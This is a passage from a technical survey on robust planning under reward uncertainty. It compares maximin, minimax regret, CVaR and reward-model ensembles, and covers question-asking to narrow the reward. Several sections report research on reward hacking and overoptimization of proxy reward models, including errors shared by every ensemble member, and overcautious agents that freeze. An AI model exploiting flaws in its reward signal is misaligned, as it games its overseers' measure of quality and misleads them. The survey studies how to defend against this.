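A reward set defined only by a correlation includes many implausible functions, so Liu and colleagues also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights. The adversary chooses the weights. The method, Linear Max-Min, first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and on the same scale under the reference policy. It then alternates between solving numerically for the worst weights and training the policy on the resulting reward. In practice, it requires the weights on the transformed features to be non-negative, which is not equivalent to requiring non-negative weights on the original features.

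They tested this version in Traffic and Pandemic, first against an adversary limited to the proxy's features and then against one that could use the true reward's features. The true reward replaces speed with commuting time in Traffic and adds political cost in Pandemic.

| Environment | Adversary's features | ORPO | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Proxy's | −0.69 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
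| Traffic | True reward's | −0.83 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic | Proxy's | −2.41 | −1.11 | 0.65 |
| Pandemic | True reward's | −2.65 | −1.11 | −0.17 |

With the right features, Linear Max-Min has a positive worst case, so it is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. It loses this guarantee in both environments when the features are wrong, and in Traffic its worst case falls below that of Max-Min, which does not rely on the features. It still has a higher true return than Max-Min in both environments, at −675 against −750 in Traffic and −9.9 against −11.0 in Pandemic.

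A designer can also use the worst-case weights to see where a policy is vulnerable. In Pandemic, the adversary put a weight of 0.97 on political cost against the Linear Max-Min policy, which had never encountered that feature in training. It put no weight on that feature against the Max-Min policy, which incurred no political cost.

### Ensembles of reward models

Language-model training often uses a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. One can represent uncertainty about the reward by training an ensemble of reward models, for example from different random starting points, which gives a finite set of candidate rewards.

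*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) compares three ways to combine the reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models score one response 4, 5 and 9, and all score another response 5. The first response has the higher mean, 6 against 5. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 5 against 4, and by the mean minus half the variance, 5 against 3.67. The entropic risk measure that Hahami and colleagues study also gives a variance penalty if the scores for a response are normally distributed, since it then equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

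Taking the lowest score for each response is more cautious than maximin over the list of reward models. Maximin would average each model's scores over all prompts and responses, then take the lowest average. The per-response rule lets the adversary switch models between responses, just as the per-step rule in inverse reward design lets it switch reward functions between states.

Training reward models on people's comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt. The model with the lowest constant may therefore mostly determine the worst case, as in inverse reward design. To address this, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts each model's average over held-out responses to the same prompt before taking the minimum. Its reward models are implicit, since direct preference optimisation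 trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

Other recent methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies one when choosing the best of N responses, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds reward uncertainty into policy training. Outside language models, Singha's *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when simulated human annotators disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with baselines. Singha assumes that the proxy's expected error is small wherever both kinds of disagreement are small.

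### Errors that every member shares

That assumption fails if all the reward models have the same error. Suppose three models all overrate long answers, scoring a long, useless answer 6, 7 and 7 and a short, good one 5, 5 and 5. The useless answer ranks higher by the mean, by the lowest score and by the mean minus half the variance.

*Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported this problem early on. According to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, that study found that ensembles help more when their members already differ before they learn from human preferences, but that some failures remain exploitable in every member. Afrin and Shihab explain why. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation c, the error of their mean score has variance

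σ² [ 1/J + c(J − 1)/J ]

With five models, this is 0.2σ² if the errors are independent and 0.6σ² if c is 0.5. When c is 0.5, adding more models can't bring it below 0.5σ², so the mean of even a huge ensemble is no more reliable than the mean of two independent models. Once the models share a common zero, the expected variance among their scores for a response is σ²(1 − c)(J − 1)/J, so as c rises, the models agree more even though their mean gets less reliable.

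An error shared by all the members can't be detected from their scores alone. Suppose each response's true quality were higher by some amount h, which may differ between responses, and every model's error on that response were lower by h. The scores would not change, so any rule that uses only those scores treats the two cases alike, however cautious it is.

Optimisation makes the shared error worse, because a search for high scores also finds responses with large errors. Afrin and Shihab bound how much the mean score is expected to overstate the quality of the best-scoring of K responses. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the bound is √(2v log K), ignoring constant offsets, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. For 100 responses, the bound is 3.0σ with one model, 2.4σ with five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.4σ with five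 independent models, where σ is the standard deviation of one model's error. If the errors are normal and independent across responses, the largest of the K errors does grow at this rate.

Detecting a shared error requires a separate measure of quality, which has errors too. If an auditor treats a stronger model as the truth, that model's mistakes look like an error that every ensemble member shares. Afrin and Shihab recommend two measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate model, because independent errors cancel out of the covariance between the two sets of estimates. The language-model results above use only one measure, the larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a larger reward model as the truth, and found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

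In the test by Liu and colleagues, the ensemble had the highest proxy score, but its true return was 16.12, compared with 16.32 for Max-Min and 15.97 for the reference policy. This doesn't show that ensembles are generally worse, because the five members of this one started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seeds during fine-tuning, so they probably shared many errors. The test also used their mean score rather than the lowest.

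### Minimax regret at this scale

None of the deep-learning and language-model methods in this section trains a policy to minimise its largest regret over a set of rewards. Liu and colleagues propose a related objective for future work, minimising regret over the unknown correlation ρ. The regret at each ρ would be the gap between the policy's worst-case return and the best worst-case return achievable at that ρ. This would help with choosing ρ, but the planner would still use maximin over the rewards at each ρ. They cite a 2025 paper by Sadek and colleagues that uses minimax regret to stop agents from learning the wrong goal, but in that paper the adversary chooses the training environment, not the reward.

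For a small ensemble, minimax regret over rewards looks feasible with the method for finite lists. Five reward models would need six training runs, one per model to estimate its best achievable average score and one to train the final policy. However, a policy trained against a flawed reward model may reach that model's best score by exploiting the flaw, and the regret would then partly compare the final policy with behaviour nobody wants.

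Correlated-proxy sets pose a more basic problem for minimax regret because they allow arbitrarily high or low rewards for state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. If a policy could visit such a pair, it has unlimited regret either way, since the reward could be arbitrarily high if it avoids the pair and arbitrarily low if it visits. Minimax regret therefore can't rank the policies unless the designer limits the rewards of unvisited pairs. Maximin still works without these limits because it can choose among the policies that avoid those pairs.

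Even when every regret is finite, the two rules can produce very different policies. For the two candidates in the robot example, the maximin policy takes Shortcut 4.8% of the time, while the minimax-regret policy would take it 64% of the time. Results for Max-Min are therefore weak evidence of how a minimax-regret version would perform.

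## What each rule does in unfamiliar states

Maximin and minimax regret differ most in unfamiliar states, where the candidate rewards disagree widely. We can compare them with the other rules in one small problem. A robot can take a familiar route, worth v under every candidate reward, or an unfamiliar one, whose value x ranges from −L to U depending on the candidate. Because v lies between those bounds, either route could be better.

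### One formula for entering unfamiliar ground

If the robot enters the unfamiliar ground with probability p, its expected value is v + p(x − v). The worst case, x = −L, gives v − p(v + L), which is highest at p = 0. A maximin robot therefore never enters, and the upper bound U has no effect on its choice.

For minimax regret, the earlier rule for two options applies: if an option's advantage lies between −a and b, the planner takes it with probability b/(a + b). The advantage of entering lies between −(v + L) and U − v, so the robot enters with probability

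p = (U − v) / (U + L)

In the three-route example, Shortcut is worth between −10 and 18 and Detour is worth 2, so p = 16/28, or about 0.57, as before. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a more general formula for a health planner who divides patients between two treatments and knows only an interval for each treatment's average benefit. When one treatment's average benefit is known exactly, that formula reduces to the one above.

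A planner that maximises expected value enters if the mean of x is above v. A CVaR planner uses the tail mean, which rises from −L towards the overall mean as the tail fraction τ goes from 0 to 1, so the planner behaves in a way between maximin and expected value. If the posterior spreads x evenly between the bounds, the tail mean is −L + τ(U + L)/2. For Shortcut's bounds, the CVaR planner then enters only if τ is above 0.86.

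The table shows the probability of entering when v = 2 and the posterior is even. The mean of x is 4 in every row, and only the width of the range changes.

| Range of x | Expected value | CVaR, worst half | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| −10 to 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| −96 to 104 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

### Minimax regret does not avoid the unknown

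As both bounds move outwards by equal amounts, the probability that the minimax-regret robot enters tends to one half. It falls towards one half in the table, where the mean of x is 4, but rises towards it if the mean is 0. The unfamiliar route is then worse on average than the familiar one, and the other three rules keep the robot out whenever the range is wider than −2 to 2. The minimax-regret robot enters with probability 0.17 if the range is −3 to 3, 0.43 if it is −14 to 14, and 0.49 if it is −100 to 100, so it crosses more often when it knows less about the ground.

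This is because regret counts a missed benefit as heavily as a harm of the same size. Manski presents this symmetry as an advantage. Conventional hypothesis tests limit the probability of wrongly adopting a new treatment, control the probability of wrongly rejecting one less strictly, and ignore the size of the loss from each error. Regret multiplies the probability of each error by the size of the loss. This argument is strong in medicine, because a patient who misses an effective treatment is as badly off as one who suffers an equal harm.

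Manski's planner can also spread the risk, which a single robot can't. A planner who gives 57% of patients the new treatment knows roughly what the average outcome will be under each candidate. A robot that crosses with probability 0.57 makes only one choice, and if it crosses and the patch is lava, the 43% chance that it would have gone round doesn't reduce the loss. The argument for mixing therefore suits a fleet of a hundred robots better than a single robot. Forbidding the robot to randomise doesn't make it cautious either, because it then enters whenever the midpoint of the range is above v, however wide the range is, exactly as an expected-value planner with an even posterior would.

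Minimax regret does become cautious when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit for a reward that is at most 1 and has no lower limit. With v = 0 and U = 1, the entry formula gives 1/(1 + L), which is 1% for L = 99 and tends to zero as L grows. Plaut proves that an algorithm that commits in the first round whatever the input can have infinite expected regret, and argues for inaction when the evidence is insufficient.

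So a designer who believes that failures can be far worse than windfalls should put that belief into the bounds, because the planning rules don't supply it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) similarly notes that agents that try to be optimistic about opportunities and pessimistic about dangers need additional modelling assumptions to tell the two apart in an unknown environment. If both bounds are infinite, as they are for correlated proxies in states the reference policy never visits, every choice of p has infinite regret and the formula gives no answer.

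### Maximin also avoids unknown goods

A maximin robot turns down good prospects as readily as bad ones. If the unfamiliar route is worth between 1.9 and 1,000 and the familiar one is worth 2, the robot takes the familiar one to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their own planner.

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes the resulting behaviour in a grid world whose goal lies outside the mapped area. If the penalty for uncertainty is slightly too high, the agent keeps moving and replanning inside the mapped area but never leaves it. The paper calls this exploration paralysis. It adds that the same hesitation is sensible if the unknown region contains credible threats, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour alone whether its caution is justified.

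Noisy evidence doesn't help a maximin robot. Suppose a sensor reads the value of the patch with normally distributed error, and the robot decides in advance how to respond to each reading. No reading rules out a harmful patch. If the patch is harmful, any plan that sometimes enters has an expected value below v. The best guarantee is therefore v, which the robot gets by ignoring the sensor and staying out. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove this for a large class of choices between a status quo and a new policy. Evidence changes the maximin choice only if it removes the bad candidates from the reward set, for example when the designer discards candidates that the readings make very unlikely.

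A minimax-regret planner does use the readings. In the main example of Montiel Olea and colleagues, a policy maker has a noisy estimate of a policy's effect in a neighbouring country, and knows that the effect at home differs from the neighbour's by at most D. The robot's equivalent of this estimate is a reading from a nearby patch, expressed as an advantage over the familiar route. If D is less than about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the noise, the robot should enter whenever its reading is positive. If D is larger, there are infinitely many minimax-regret plans. Under one, the probability of entering rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the reading goes from −ρ to ρ, where ρ is a threshold smaller than D. As the noise shrinks, ρ approaches D and this plan approaches the entry formula.

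The same paper shows that dominance can't determine which plan is right. For any two plans, each does better than the other in some possible world, as long as the data can leave open which option is better.

### When no route is familiar

The formula assumes that the robot has somewhere safe to go. If every route crosses unfamiliar ground and the routes are independent, a maximin robot takes the one with the highest lower bound. Suppose route P is worth between −10 and 18, and route Q between −12 and 60. The maximin robot takes P because its worst case is better by 2. Q could be better than P by as much as 70 or worse by as much as 30, so a minimax-regret robot takes Q with probability 0.7.

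If the lower bounds are equal, maximin ranks the routes equally. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when both options are unknown and can be arbitrarily bad, every decision rule is typically maximin. Staying put doesn't solve the problem if the candidate reward functions also assign different values to it, for example because a robot that stops in a corridor may be blocking an ambulance.

A coupled reward set can break the tie. If the routes have equal nominal values and a single limit applies to the whole vector of errors, the penalty that Gadot and colleagues derived is lowest for an even split, so the maximin planner spreads its choices instead of freezing. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum summary of investment research by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, concludes that doing nothing is only one of N options and should get a share of 1/N if it is as ambiguous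 as the others.

Spreading choices evenly limits how much an adversary can take but doesn't make any route safe. According to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, an agent in a fully general environment can't guarantee safety without some outside guidance.

### Novelty that the features miss

Every rule so far relies on a wide range between −L and U to mark the ground as unfamiliar. With linear feature weights, a candidate's reward for a state depends only on the state's features, so if lava has the same features as dirt, each candidate gives both the same reward. The candidates agree about dirt, so they also agree about lava, but their agreement is no evidence about lava. The range shrinks to a single number, and if that number is above v, all four rules send the robot across.

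This can happen to a robot that identifies terrain with a classifier that has no category for lava, as in one of the Lavaland conditions. A larger reward set doesn't help unless it includes candidates that use some other feature. Decision theory doesn't solve the problem either because, as Manski points out, it assumes that the decision maker can list every possible state of the world, and doesn't account for unlisted ones.

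Features that are too sensitive cause the opposite error. If a change in the light gives familiar ground an unusual reading, the candidate reward functions may assign it different rewards even though nothing relevant has changed, and the maximin robot will avoid ground it has crossed many times. A good representation has to capture the differences that matter for the reward and leave out the rest.

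*From Curiosity to Caution* tests a way to detect unfamiliar responses from language models. It trains a small network to predict the features that a fixed network computes for familiar responses. If the small network predicts a new response's features badly, the method treats the response as unfamiliar and lowers its score. Using the reward model's own features worked far better than using those of a network with random weights, at every penalty strength tested. However, a response that gets too high a reward because its features look ordinary will probably also pass the novelty check, which relies on the same features.

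### Candidates under which everything is bad

Suppose the three-route robot has a fourth candidate, D, under which the whole errand is a mistake and every route scores −50.

| Route | A | B | C | D | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 | 18 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | −50 | −50 | 16 |
| Shortcut | −10 | 5 | 18 | −50 | −50 | 12 |

Every route, and every mixture of routes, now has a worst case of −50, so maximin no longer gives a reason to avoid the patch. No route has regret under D, because all routes score the same there, so the minimax-regret robot still takes Shortcut with probability 4/7. Expected value also ranks the routes as before. If the four candidates are equally likely, a CVaR planner is indifferent when its tail is 25% or less, because the tail then contains only D. With a 50% tail, it averages D with the next worst candidate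 and prefers Detour.

Leximin can break the tie by comparing the tied options' second-worst scores, then their third-worst, and so on. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) discusses this rule alongside maximin. Here leximin selects Detour, whose second-worst score is 2. But this works only for exact ties. If Shortcut scores −49 under D and the other routes still score −50, both maximin and leximin send the robot across the patch every time. The robot then risks losing 12 under A to gain 1 under D, where every route scores about −50. The minimax-regret choice doesn't change, because Detour's regret under D is only 1.

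This low-ceiling problem is an extreme form of maximin's sensitivity to the zero point. A designer can remove it by subtracting Detour's score from every route's score under each candidate. This makes every score in D's column zero and restores the old choice.

Minimax regret has a related weakness. The 4/7 mixture has a regret of 6.86 under A and C but only 1.29 under B. Suppose the robot can also take a pointless action that reduces its reward by 5 under B and doesn't change it under the other candidates. This raises the regret under B to 6.29, which is still below 6.86, so the largest regret doesn't change and the rule doesn't penalise the action. A lexicographic version, which minimises the largest regret and then reduces the smaller ones, would rule the action out.

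### Evidence from uncertain environments

The best experimental evidence for minimax regret in new situations comes from cases where the environment is uncertain but the designer trusts the reward function. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies policies that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In one test, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. Going to the corner usually earns the same reward as going to the cheese, so training may produce a policy that goes to the corner.

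Their theorems compare two training objectives. A maze is distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for reaching the corner can lose more than C there, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a fraction α of training mazes are distinguishing, and training stops within ε of the highest average return. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that fails in every distinguishing maze can still meet this stopping criterion, because it loses at most α on average. If a fraction β of the mazes are distinguishing, such a policy falls short of the highest average return by more than βC. The theorem shows only that training may produce this policy.

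This can't happen under minimax regret. The policy sees the whole maze, so some policy can take the best path to the cheese in every maze, which makes the minimax regret zero. Any policy whose maximum regret is at most ε loses at most ε on average, whatever mazes come later.

In the experiments, an adversary kept a store of mazes on which the current policy had high estimated regret, and trained the policy on them. One version could only replay mazes it had drawn from the training distribution. Another, ACCEL, could also edit them. The baseline was ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes.

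Ordinary training produced policies that went to the corner unless about 10% of training mazes were distinguishing. With the regret-based methods, 1% was enough. In a second environment, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, ordinary training needed about 1%, and several of the regret-based methods needed less. When ACCEL had exact values for the best achievable return, it avoided this kind of failure in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000.

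A realistic adversary has to estimate the best achievable return. In the third environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ACCEL with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate, which used the highest return the policy had ever achieved in a maze. High returns rarely happen by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimated regret was too low in the mazes that mattered most. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is a more recent attempt to improve such estimates.

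Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin, with an adversary that looked for mazes where the policy earned little. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Only about 18% of ordinary training mazes were unsolvable. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has the same effect as candidate D. Every policy scores zero there, so all policies have the same worst case and maximin is indifferent between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the policies did badly mainly because they had no reward to learn from, a problem that would not affect a planner that solves a linear program. They also prove that the indifference alone is enough for maximin to allow the wrong goal.

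In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) first argued that if there is a clear gap between success and failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then every minimax-regret policy does too. Maximin does not guarantee this.

The low-ceiling argument against maximin also applies to uncertain rewards, since it requires only one candidate reward function under which no policy can score well. The case for minimax regret is much harder to extend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward for reaching the cheese even in the rare mazes, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. A robot at the edge of an unfamiliar patch has no trusted reward to train on for that patch.

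The three-route robot also can't see which candidate is right, whereas the mouse's policy can see the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for policies with incomplete information. The permitted shortfall becomes ε plus the minimax regret, minus the smallest regret that any policy could achieve in the situations that actually arise. If the patch is harmful, Detour has zero regret, so even with exact optimisation the guarantee allows the robot a shortfall of 6.86. The minimax-regret mixture falls short by that full amount, with an expected score of −4.86 when Detour would have earned 2.

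## What caution costs, and when to ask instead

A robot that is uncertain whether an unfamiliar patch is harmful can ask a person before choosing a route. Asking takes time, so the planner needs to compute how much the robot could lose by acting without asking.

### Measuring caution

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier scored policies in three ways:

- **Worst-case value** is the least the policy earns in expectation if the true reward is in the set. The number gives no information about what other policies would have earned.
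- **Largest regret** limits how much better any other policy could do, whichever candidate is true. If it is zero, the chosen policy is optimal for every candidate, and no further information about the reward could improve the choice.
- **True regret** is the loss under the true reward. It guarantees nothing in practice, because a planner that could compute it would already know the true reward. In an experiment, the experimenter knows that reward and can check how a policy really did.

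For the three-route robot, the first two measures rank the policies differently, and true regret depends on which candidate is right.

| Policy | Worst-case value | Largest regret | True regret if A (harmful) | If B (neutral) | If C (valuable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 2 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Shortcut | −10 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut with probability 4/7, otherwise Detour | −4.86 | 6.86 | 6.86 | 1.29 | 6.86 |

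A designer who looks only at Detour's worst-case value sees the guarantee of 2 and not the possible loss of 16.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose somebody offers to tell the robot which candidate is right. It would then earn 2 under A, 5 under B or 18 under C. The most reward it should give up for this answer depends on the rule it uses.

| Rule | Score without the answer | Score with the answer | Most it should pay |
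|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | Mean value of 4.33 | Mean value of 8.33 | 4 |
| Maximin | Worst-case value of 2 | Worst-case value of 2 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret of 6.86 | Largest regret of 0 | 6.86 |

The maximin robot would use an answer it could get without losing reward, since it would take Shortcut on learning that C is right. But its rule gives it no reason to give up reward for an answer, because the answer might be A, and then it would take Detour and earn 2 as before.

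The same is true of every reward set described by linear constraints. Some reward in the set minimizes the best achievable value, and that minimum equals the maximin value. If every answer is consistent with this reward, the reward stays in the set and the guarantee never rises. With a finite list of candidate rewards, the guarantee can rise. In the terrain example where the robot may cross only one terrain, learning which candidate is right raises it from 1 to 3.

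### Choosing a question

Regan and Boutilier used bound queries, which usually split the interval for one reward at its midpoint, and compared two ways to choose which state-action pair to query. Halving the largest gap selects the pair with the widest interval and requires no planning. The current-solution method multiplies the width of each pair's interval by how often the current policy visits that pair, and selects the pair with the largest product.

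The current-solution method works poorly with a policy that avoids uncertainty. A maximin robot that takes Detour never visits the patch, so the patch's product is zero and the robot never asks about it. The minimax-regret robot crosses the patch with probability 4/7, so it does ask.

Regret also shows directly which intervals matter. Let g be the best policy for the witness reward. The largest regret of f is r·(g − f) under that reward. In a box set, the witness reward is at its upper bound wherever g goes more often than f, and at its lower bound wherever f goes more often. If an answer moves such a bound to the midpoint of an interval of width Δ(s, a), the regret of f against g falls by

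½ |g(s, a) − f(s, a)| Δ(s, a)

If the two policies visit a state-action pair equally often, its reward doesn't affect this comparison, however uncertain that reward is. The opposite answer leaves the regret of f against g unchanged, but it rules out other candidate reward functions, which may let the planner switch to a better policy.

Asking about a point other than the midpoint is sometimes better. The patch adds w to Shortcut's score, where w lies between −15 and 13. If the robot asks whether w is at least −1, the midpoint, "yes" makes Shortcut the best route under every remaining candidate, but "no" leaves a minimax regret of 1.71. If it asks instead whether w is at least −3, where the two routes tie, either answer reduces the minimax regret to zero, though the interval for w is still 16 or 12 wide, down from 28.

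Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general version of this test. They measure how uninformative feedback is by the smallest worst-case loss any choice can achieve given that feedback. In planning, this loss is the minimax regret. They then choose the next piece of feedback that most reduces this loss in the worst case. For the robot, that favours asking about −3 over −1. For one-off decisions, Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, had already shown that a program can find the best next question in polynomial time under several such criteria.

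### The 2009 comparison with maximin

Regan and Boutilier tested both question-selection methods with both worst-case rules on 20 random problems with 50 reward intervals each. Minimax regret with current-solution questions reached zero regret in under 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per interval. At that point 67.8% of the original reward uncertainty remained. Spreading 100 questions evenly would have halved every interval twice and left 25% of the uncertainty. The regret-guided questions therefore went mostly to a few rewards that affected the choice of policy.

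In a second problem, allocating computing resources among servers, regret-guided questions covered roughly 12% of the reward space, compared with about 68% for maximin.

This is good evidence for using regret to choose questions when the rewards vary independently. It may not extend to coupled sets, because the random problems used box sets. In a box set, a maximin planner uses only the lower bounds, so only a "yes" helps. In a coupled set, either answer can help. If the rewards for terrains X and Y must add up to 2, learning that X is worth at most 1 also shows that Y is worth at least 1. A maximin planner would probably waste fewer questions on such a set.

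A later test shows that regret-guided questions can work when states share reward parameters, although it doesn't include maximin. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) models a system that guides people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. At each of 14 steps, the system can wait, give a prompt at one of several levels of intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. The reward is a sum of terms for finishing, progress, delay and prompting, and its 12 unknown parameters are shared across about 3,000 state-action pairs. Regret fell to 20% of its starting level after about 12 questions and to zero after about 60.

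These results depended on how the planner computed regret between questions. To respond within a second, it compared its policy with a short list containing fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. When the list stayed fixed, the upper bound on regret stalled at about 18% of its starting level after roughly 40 questions. The better version updated the list during the ten seconds it allowed for each reply, deleting policies that the answers had ruled out and adding more relevant ones. A planner with an incomplete list should add the list's possible error to the computed regret before deciding whether to stop.

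### Real people's answers

The 2009 and 2011 experiments used simulated answers, but for *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues questioned real people. Each question compared two possible outcomes of a national heart-allocation policy, described by six measures such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. The 26 people who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Those who gave up stopped after 8.3 on average. A method that removes most of the regret in its first dozen questions is therefore much more useful than one that needs all 60 to reduce it at all.

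In simulation, a minimax-regret method needed more questions than the hybrid method that Zilberstein and colleagues designed. But they had adapted the minimax-regret method to estimate all six weights to a fixed accuracy, so it could no longer stop once the choice of policy was clear, which is its main advantage. They did this so that the estimates could be used with any later set of policies. This is useful because, as they point out, a regret bound for one set of feasible options does not generally hold for another. For example, when the three-route robot discovered a fourth route, its minimax regret rose from 6.86 to 12.57.

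Wrong answers are a more serious problem for a worst-case planner. If the planner treats each answer as a hard constraint, one mistake can remove the true reward from the set, and the computed regret may then no longer bound the true regret. The utility functions fitted to the participants' answers predicted only 75.8% of their replies to ten further questions. Some of the errors may come from assuming that utility is a weighted sum, but others probably come from inconsistent answers. Allowing a margin of 0.1 on the utility scale raised the figure to 91.2%. A planner can allow a similar margin by inferring from a stated preference only that the preferred option is not worse than the other by more than the margin. The reward set then shrinks more slowly but is more likely to keep the true reward.

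The form of the question also matters. Weng and Zanuttini's *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* asks a tutor to compare sequences of rewards, so the tutor doesn't have to judge whether a reward is above some number.

### Questions that narrow an inverse-reward-design posterior

In inverse reward design, a single proxy mostly shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) gets more information by repeatedly asking the designer to choose the best of a small set of reward functions. If none of them produces the ideal behaviour, the choice shows which of the suboptimal behaviours the designer prefers.

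Suppose Alice wants a flight-booking assistant. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. Her best training option is a 7-dollar nonstop flight, but a proxy that ignores whether a flight is overnight selects it too. The planner can instead ask her to choose between two proxies, one that selects a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that selects an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she shows that she dislikes flying overnight by choosing the second proxy.

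The paper tests two kinds of question. A discrete query offers a few complete reward functions, and a feature query asks the designer to set one or more weights while the rest stay fixed. For both, the program searches for the question with the highest expected information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the true reward. The tests used flight shopping and a 10-by-10 grid, with 20 features and 20 simulated answers per run. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small queries gave lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Larger queries did better on the first question, when the planner did not yet have a rough estimate of what the designer wanted.

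The method plans for the posterior mean, so it doesn't make the robot cautious during learning. The robot also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava, however many questions it asks.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, addressed both limitations. The robot collects a batch of environments it meets in use, and the designer answers the same query separately for each one. The posterior after one environment becomes the prior for the next, and the final posterior carries over to the next batch. Liampas again simulated the designer's answers. The table counts every answer, so a query about five environments counts as five answers.

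| Method | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| One training environment | About 50 to come close to optimal |
| 4 batches of 5 environments | 30 |
| 11 batches of 5 environments | 15 |
| Batches of 10 environments | 10 |
| 6 batches of 5 environments, with new features in each batch | About 40 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the planner identified the true reward exactly, which it never did with one environment. Asking about different environments apparently helped more than asking repeatedly about the same one. In the last row, features that had been zero in earlier batches became nonzero. The planner already had a weight for each of them, so this doesn't test what happens when the robot's representation omits a feature.

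Liampas also measured how much reward was lost to caution while the robot was learning. The cautious planners used either the lowest sampled reward in each state or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Early on, their routes were less uncertain than those of a planner that used the mean, but earned much less true reward. With very cautious settings, the robot stayed near its starting point, a failure that Liampas calls "blindness to success". The answers the robot received eventually eliminated the loss, but the mean planner became optimal at about the same time, so caution was no longer needed.

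### Learning the reward or improving the policy

A robot may be very unsure how bad lava is but already know that it should go around it, so information gain about the reward is not quite the right goal for a planner. In a 2025 paper where the planner asks an expert for demonstrations, Bajgar and colleagues compared a method that seeks information about the reward with one that seeks information about where the current policy loses value.

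On random 10-by-10 grids with only two possible starting states, the best method weighted the possible loss in each state by how often the policy visits it. It reached zero true regret by the 50th question, ahead of the method that targeted the reward. Without this weighting, targeting regret did no better than targeting the reward. The current-solution method uses visit frequencies for the same reason. On 8-by-8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, targeting regret and targeting the reward worked about equally well, because almost every state mattered.

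Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of questions. The limit shows that the questioning eventually ends, but it is far too loose for planning how many questions to ask. With 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, fairly reliable demonstrations (β = 4), and a requirement that regret be below 0.1 with 90% probability, the limit is about 1.5 trillion questions.

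Choosing a good question also depends on the posterior being uncertain about what the demonstrations don't reveal. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from demonstrations by people who attend to some features and neglect others. Someone who shows the arm how to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop but forget about the distance to people. The ordinary posterior can then put high probability on a wrong estimate of how much that distance matters. The method detects the neglected features, discards what the demonstrations implied about them, and then asks the person to compare pairs of movements. In simulation, this earned 13.0% more reward than standard questioning after five questions. In a study with 12 participants, naming the neglected feature before each question also helped.

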